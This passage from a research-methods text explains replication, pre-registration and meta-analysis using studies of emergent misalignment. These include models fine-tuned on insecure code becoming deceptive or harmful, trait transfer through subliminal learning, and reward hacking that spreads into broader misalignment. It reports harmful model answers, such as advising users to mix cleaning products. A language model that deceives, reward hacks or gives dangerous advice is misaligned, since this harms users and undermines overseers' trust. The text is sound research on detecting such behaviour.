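Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter rule of running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. They tested it with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on tasks where the true effect was zero. In one task, models compared pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. In 32 of the 44 cases (73%) where a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next. But a result counted as a false effect if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Random choices would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would fail to recur by chance alone. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that chance results tend not to repeat on fresh data.

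Researchers can get fresh data for a fine-tuning study without waiting for a new model. They can register the plan, then train with new seeds and have someone else write the test items.

### Changes to the plan and exploratory results

Researchers may depart from a plan if they say so. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, has a table comparing what the researchers registered with what they did. They had planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. They also used 540 scores from a pilot that the plan had excluded. These departures are serious, but the table lets readers decide which results to discount.

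In exploratory work, meaning analysis not planned in advance, researchers can report anything they find, including hand-picked examples. They should label the work as exploratory and state how many measures, prompts, seeds and checkpoints they tried. Intervals are still useful for showing the minimum uncertainty, but a p-value chosen from many does not have its usual meaning.

Kaplan's study is a good example because it fixed the main comparison before each experiment and labelled later additions as exploratory. It also reports a failed version of the experiment that replaced the model's reasoning with filler text. The first filler included a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers that followed it were about the trip. Kaplan set those results aside, explained why and repeated the experiment with meaningless filler.

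## Replicate the result and read other replications

A dated plan limits what researchers can choose after seeing the results, but only a replication shows whether the result holds with another training run, test or model.

### What a replication renews

People use "replication" for anything from rescoring saved responses to training a new model on new data. These test different claims, so a reader should first check which parts of the original study the replication redid and which it reused.

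| Renewed | If the result recurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of the same responses | It does not depend on one judge or threshold | At least one of the judges is unreliable here |
| Responses from the same model | It was not luck in sampling | The first study probably had too few responses |
| Seed | This fine-tuning set has the effect in more than one run | Runs differ, or the first result was a fluke |
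| Test items | The behaviour extends beyond the first questions | The first questions were unusual |
| Fine-tuning set | The theme of the examples matters | Some quirk of the first set may have caused it |
| Starting model | The effect is not peculiar to one model | The effect depends on the model |

The table assumes that the second study was large enough to detect the effect. It also shows why many failed replications refute less than their titles suggest. If a researcher fine-tunes a Llama model on insecure code and finds no misalignment, that is evidence against the claim that such fine-tuning misaligns language models in general, but not against the claim that it misaligned GPT-4o.

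It is usually better to start with a close copy of the original experiment and then change one thing at a time. Changing everything at once gives the strongest support if the result recurs, but the least information if it does not, because any of the changes could be responsible.

The easiest replications require no training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* released its code, datasets and fine-tuned models, so anyone can ask those models new questions or score their answers with another judge. However, each released model still comes from a single training run.

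### Emergent misalignment in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein published the broadest replication of the insecure-code result in May 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, which came from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed for 11 of the open models. They trained the open models for one pass over 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, or 43 weight updates.

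The main test had 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception and power-seeking. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. This format also works for base models, which have had no training as assistants. The researchers counted a run as showing emergent misalignment if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

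For GPT-4o, they also used several existing tests, including Machiavelli, a set of text games that reward unethical choices. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Test | Starting model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| The 240 sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Machiavelli | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
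| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The insecure-code copy did worse on every test, although it refused harmful requests almost as often as before. Part of the 19.5-point gap on TruthfulQA exists because training on secure code improved the model. Training on insecure code lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with the starting model.

The replication found the same effect, but a smaller one. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's responses were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model. The original study had reported 20% for the insecure-code model on the same questions. With about 800 responses, the sampling error in the new figure is only about 2 points either way, too small to explain the gap. A different training run, judge or rule for incoherent answers might explain it, but this comparison cannot show which. The replication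 confirms that fine-tuning on insecure code can misalign GPT-4o, but how often the resulting model misbehaves remains uncertain.

Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on both seeds. Three more showed it on one seed.

### How much 2 of 12 can support

Later papers tend to repeat the count. Nadaf, for example, summarises the study as finding consistent misalignment in 2 of 12 models, concentrated at the largest sizes. The Wilson interval for 2 of 12 runs from 5% to 45%. Llama-3.1-8B had no second run, so it could not have met the rule. Without it, the count is 2 of 11 and the interval is 5% to 48%. Both intervals assume a random sample of open models, which this is not, since two of the 12 are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1.

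The count also depends on the amount of training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment tends to appear late, so some of the models that looked unaffected after 43 updates might have changed with more updates.

The bigger problem is that the counting rule can make low power look like a difference between seeds. The standard errors implied by the paper's p-values allow a direct test of that difference. The table shows this test for the four models whose result was significant on exactly one seed. The gaps are on the 10-point scale, and a positive gap means insecure code did more harm than secure code.

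| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | p-value for the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.005 |

For Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, the calculation assumes that both seeds had the same standard error. The paper calls the first three models inconsistent, but none of them shows a significant difference between seeds. The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper lists as not showing the effect. Its p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats 720 responses to related prompts as independent and because it is the smallest of several p-values.

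Averaged over both seeds, all three "inconsistent" models have gaps more than 2.5 standard errors above zero. Including them brings the count of models with some effect to 5 of 12, with an interval from 19% to 68%. The effect could therefore be rare in open models or occur in most of them. But insecure code does not misalign every model this strongly under these settings, since several models had gaps close to zero on both seeds.

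Schreiber and Goldstein also report that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models and a stronger one after training on medical advice. Recalculating from the published gaps, using the logarithm of model size, gives about 0.75. Excluding DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers suspected of driving the result, still leaves a correlation of about 0.67. But excluding all four models with 200 billion parameters or more lowers it to 0.34 (p = 0.37). The data support a difference between the four very large models and the nine smaller ones, but not a steady rise with size. The size of GPT-4o, one of the four, is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published it and the paper uses an outside estimate.

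An earlier study by Dickson, which Schreiber and Goldstein discuss, tested models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the opposite trend, with larger models less misaligned. The p-value was 0.07 and the study had only about 49% power, so it doesn't contradict a threshold near 200 billion parameters or provide much evidence for one.

### A forum chain

Replications on forums are smaller and much faster. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* appeared on LessWrong in August 2025. Its author asked Claude to write harmless answers with a scatological theme, kept the first 200, and trained GPT-4.1-nano on them for three passes with a batch size of one, or 600 updates. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, such as telling a user to mix household cleaning products.

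One reader asked whether the effect was tiny, since the average harmfulness score had barely moved. Another thought the answers were not especially harmful, and the author replied that mixing cleaning products can release toxic fumes. Owain Evans found the graph unclear and asked for the original paper's evaluation and a control trained on the same questions with ordinary answers. The author redrew the graph and trained the control, which gave fewer harmful answers.

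In a further comment, a reader suggested using the loss to measure how unusual each set of answers was for the model before training. The author reported about 6 nats (a unit of surprise) for the scatological answers and 3 for the ordinary ones, with both falling to about 1 by the end of training. At 6 nats, the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 at 3 nats. Because of this gap, the author doubted that the control was a fair match.

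Within about a week, someone with no background in machine learning had used the author's code to run a variation in a couple of hours. They rewrote the scatological answers in the language of non-dualism, the idea in some contemplative traditions that the self and the world are not separate. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the new model answered that power is an illusion. It gave fewer harmful answers, and only two of the eight questions still produced any with high scores.

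The rewritten answers had a starting loss of about 7 nats, even higher than the originals. If harm depended only on how far training moved the model, this version should have been the worst of the three. It wasn't, which is useful evidence against the worry about the control, though the newcomer had not designed the experiment for that purpose.

A reader of the replication objected that the model had probably learned little more than to speak in a mystical style. The new answers were also less helpful. For example, the answer about what to buy for a new cat didn't mention litter. A model that answers every question with a remark about awareness has few chances to say anything harmful, so a low score may not mean it is better aligned. To separate the two changes, the reader proposed training a model to speak in this style first and then adding the scatological content.

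Open code and quick comments led to a control, a measurement of that control's main flaw, a third dataset and a better design for the next experiment, but no condition was trained a second time. With one run per condition, there is no valid way to test at the level of training runs whether scatological data does more harm than ordinary data. Four runs in each group could have produced a significant result. Training on 200 short examples is cheap, so time was a more likely obstacle than cost. The author had done the work on holiday and did not expect to return to it for at least eight weeks.

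### Two replications that found no effect

Another forum user trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original 6,000 insecure-code examples, asked each question from one of the original paper's figures five times, and saw no misaligned answers. If there were eight questions, that makes 40 responses. A model with a true misalignment rate of 5% would give no misaligned answers to 40 independent questions 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against an effect of that size. A model with a 20% rate, as reported for GPT-4o, would give no misaligned answers in about one of every 8,000 such tests.

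With a correlation of 0.25 within questions, however, the 40 responses count as only about 20 independent ones. A 5% rate would then go unnoticed 36% of the time and a 20% rate about 1% of the time. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't change it. Under these settings, Gemini 1.5 Flash was probably less misaligned on those questions than GPT-4o had been, but it could have been as misaligned as the weaker open models.

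A reply made the same point, noting that one of the Qwen models in the original study gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. It recommended questions that ask for the answer in a code-like template, which had produced more misaligned answers from almost every model. A null result like this one also requires a check that training worked, because if the model did not learn to write insecure code, the experiment did not test the claim.

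The second case had plenty of responses but a scoring problem. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a 2026 blog post, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model with the strongest effect in the original study. To fit the model onto one rented processor, the author compressed its weights to 4 bits each and trained LoRA weights on top. GPT-4o judged 25 responses to each of 85 questions.

| Training | Scored as misaligned | Answered with code |
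|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 12% | 54% |
| Insecure code | 18% | 57% |

This replication is weaker than it first appears, because the trained models answered more than half of the questions with code. Asked how to make a quick buck, the insecure-code model wrote a web application. The judge often marked such answers as misaligned because the code had security flaws, but the model had been trained to write flawed code, so these answers don't show that the behaviour spread to other subjects. After the author removed the code answers, most of the gap between the two trained models disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided this problem for their open models by excluding samples flagged as code from the alignment scores.

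The estimate of the gap was not very precise even before the code answers were removed. With a correlation of 0.25 within questions, the 6-point difference between insecure and secure code has an interval from roughly 0 to 12 points. Removing the code answers discards over half the data, and the remaining answers come disproportionately from questions that do not invite code. The original study had also reported a misalignment rate of only about 6% for this model, so there was little misalignment to find.

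The author offers three explanations for the failure. The first is that 4-bit compression suppressed the effect. It may have, but testing this would take a matching run without compression. The second, that LoRA changes too few weights, is unlikely, because *Model Organisms* produced strong misalignment with a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible size, and Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA for all their open models. The third is limited computing power, which explains why the author stopped but not the model's behavior.

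*Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2* describes the same author's next attempts. The author trained Gemma 2 2B on bad medical advice without compression and got no misaligned answers in 40. The author had chosen Gemma because it came with tools for studying a model's internals, but it turned out to be the most resistant family in earlier tests. For the next model, from the Qwen family, the author accidentally left the training data in Gemma's chat format. The training loss still fell, so nothing looked wrong. A falling loss shows only that a model is learning its training text, not that the set-up matches the original study's.

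Running the same code on a dataset and model already known to produce misalignment would have caught several of these problems. If a released bad-advice dataset makes a susceptible Qwen model misaligned, the code, the judge and the questions are probably sound, and a null result for another model is much more informative.

### Checklists, code and data

Academic conferences have tried to make results easier to check since before emergent misalignment was reported. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes a question from the 2021 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. Recht considers the question reasonable but objects to the longer statistical rules that followed. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues instead that a checklist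 records what authors say they did and nobody verifies it, so a person who invented the results could complete one just as easily.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The study found no evidence that checklists sped this up. Across 35 combinations of conference and type of documentation, improvement was faster after the checklist in only 15. Some types had little room to improve faster, though, since 91% of papers already used open data by 2024. Descriptions of computer hardware were the exception and improved faster at all the conferences after they introduced checklists or similar guidelines.

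The paper also estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. The estimate depends on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data and 5 of 15 with open data only. The Wilson intervals for these two rates are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 for the difference. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain. Reproducible here means that another team can reach the same conclusion from the same data, so a fine-tuning study can meet this standard and still fail with a new seed.

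### Where a replication can appear

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is now an official track of NeurIPS, according to the conference's *MLRC 2026*. *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual focus on novelty does little to reward replication, and says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is worth as much as a confirmation. Authors must first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* says that submissions may examine work published in top conferences and journals since 2025, which includes the original emergent misalignment study but apparently not a claim posted only on a forum.

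Ordinary null results have fewer outlets elsewhere. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines include a category for negative results, but these must be surprising and include a deeper analysis of why the experiment turned out that way. *The Alignment Journal* began inviting submissions in 2026 and seeks more negative results and refutations, but it normally rejects evaluations of model behaviour without review unless they also advance theory. A researcher who trained one more open model on insecure code and found nothing would struggle to publish in either place.

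Access to the models is also becoming an obstacle. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027. After that, outside researchers will not be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment with a new seed through this service. They can still rescore saved responses and, until OpenAI retires the underlying model, query existing fine-tuned copies.

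### Repeats of other findings

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had already lost access to fine-tuning for the GPT models in the study they repeated. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through unrelated data. A "teacher" model, told to love pandas, for instance, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on those numbers then names pandas as its favourite animal more often.

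The original code ran with few changes, which left time for new tests. The team trained students with five seeds and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The main result recurred in Qwen2.5-7B, and some effects were very large. The student whose teacher had been told to favour Donald Trump named him in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for one control. But for three of the ten animals, Qwen students named the animal less often than the control did. Ministral 8B, which the original study had not used, showed almost no effect.

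All five students of a given teacher trained on the same 10,000 examples, so the intervals reflect variation between seeds but not the choice of examples. The teacher had written 30,000 examples, so it would have been easy to draw a fresh sample for each student. Liu and colleagues account for the choice of examples by repeating their in-context experiment with ten new sets and resampling the questions and the example sets separately in their bootstrap. For sports advice, their two formats differed by 32 points, with an interval from 22 to 42, close to the 30-point difference for financial advice.

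A study with another purpose can also include replications. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The study replicated two earlier findings: models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned in general, and this largely stopped when the training prompts described the hacking as acceptable. It then tried to get the same protection by fine-tuning on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that belief, but the documents did not prevent the misalignment. This null result is more convincing because the prompts had worked in the same set-up, which shows that the tests could detect protection.

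A replication may support one claim in a paper but not another. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice and 50 responses to each of the eight questions. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a spike in the size of the training updates and a sudden turn in the LoRA weights. The replication showed no clear spike of that kind, and the turns did not consistently coincide with misaligned answers.

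### Pool small studies

Several small studies can be more informative together than any one of them is alone. A meta-analysis combines them by averaging their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is better than counting how many studies were significant, because that count depends mostly on their power.

Suppose five researchers each train a different open model on insecure and secure code and publish the difference between the two misalignment rates:

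| Study | Difference in points | Standard error | Weight if all effects are equal | Weight with random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 5 | 10% | 17% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 16% | 19% |
| C | 1 | 3 | 29% | 22% |
| D | 12 | 3 | 29% | 22% |
| E | −2 | 4 | 16% | 19% |

The simplest method assumes the true effect is the same in every study. Each study's weight is w = 1/s², where s is its standard error. The weighted average is 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9. But the same training affects different models differently, so the assumption is almost certainly false here.

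A random-effects model assumes that the true effects themselves vary, with a standard deviation called τ (tau). To estimate it, the researcher first measures how far the k results scatter around the simple average:

Q = sum of w × (result − average)²

If only sampling error separated the studies, Q would be about k − 1, which is 4 in this example. It is actually 16.5. A common estimate turns the excess into a variance:

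τ² = (Q − (k − 1))/(sum of w − sum of w²/sum of w)

If the result is negative, the researcher uses zero. Here τ² is about 42, so τ is about 6.5 points. The new weights, 1/(s² + τ²), are more equal than the old ones because even a perfectly precise study would cover only one model.

The random-effects average is 6.7 points. With so few studies, the interval should allow for uncertainty in τ. The Hartung-Knapp method, which uses the t-distribution, gives an interval of −3 to 16 points, about three times as wide as the first interval. The prediction interval for the effect in one further model runs from about −17 to 30 points. Five small studies of this kind cannot establish even the direction of the average effect, although an analysis that assumed equal effects would have given a clear result.

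Pooled studies also have to measure the same thing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that emergent misalignment results are hard to compare when they come from different datasets, models, training settings, questions, judges or thresholds. An average score on a 10-point scale has to be converted before it can be averaged with a misalignment rate. If the original teams have published their models' responses, one judge can rescore them all, which removes at least the difference between judges. Several seeds from one team should usually count as one study because they share a training set and a test. If every study used the same eight questions, pooling does not reduce the uncertainty about other questions.

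Unpublished null results are harder to deal with. In the example, only A and D are significant on their own. If the other three researchers had not published, the pooled effect would be 13.7 points, twice as large. The estimate of τ would fall from 6.5 points to 1, so the evidence would also look far more consistent than it is. Statistical checks for missing studies rely on signs such as larger effects in smaller studies, but they have little power with five results and almost none with two.

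A search limited to conference papers would have missed both of the failed replications above, since one is a forum comment and the other a blog post. Including such sources helps, although people are also more likely to post about a striking result than a dull one. Registration helps more, because a public plan records a study even if the researcher never reports the outcome. Anyone pooling the evidence can then at least count the missing results.
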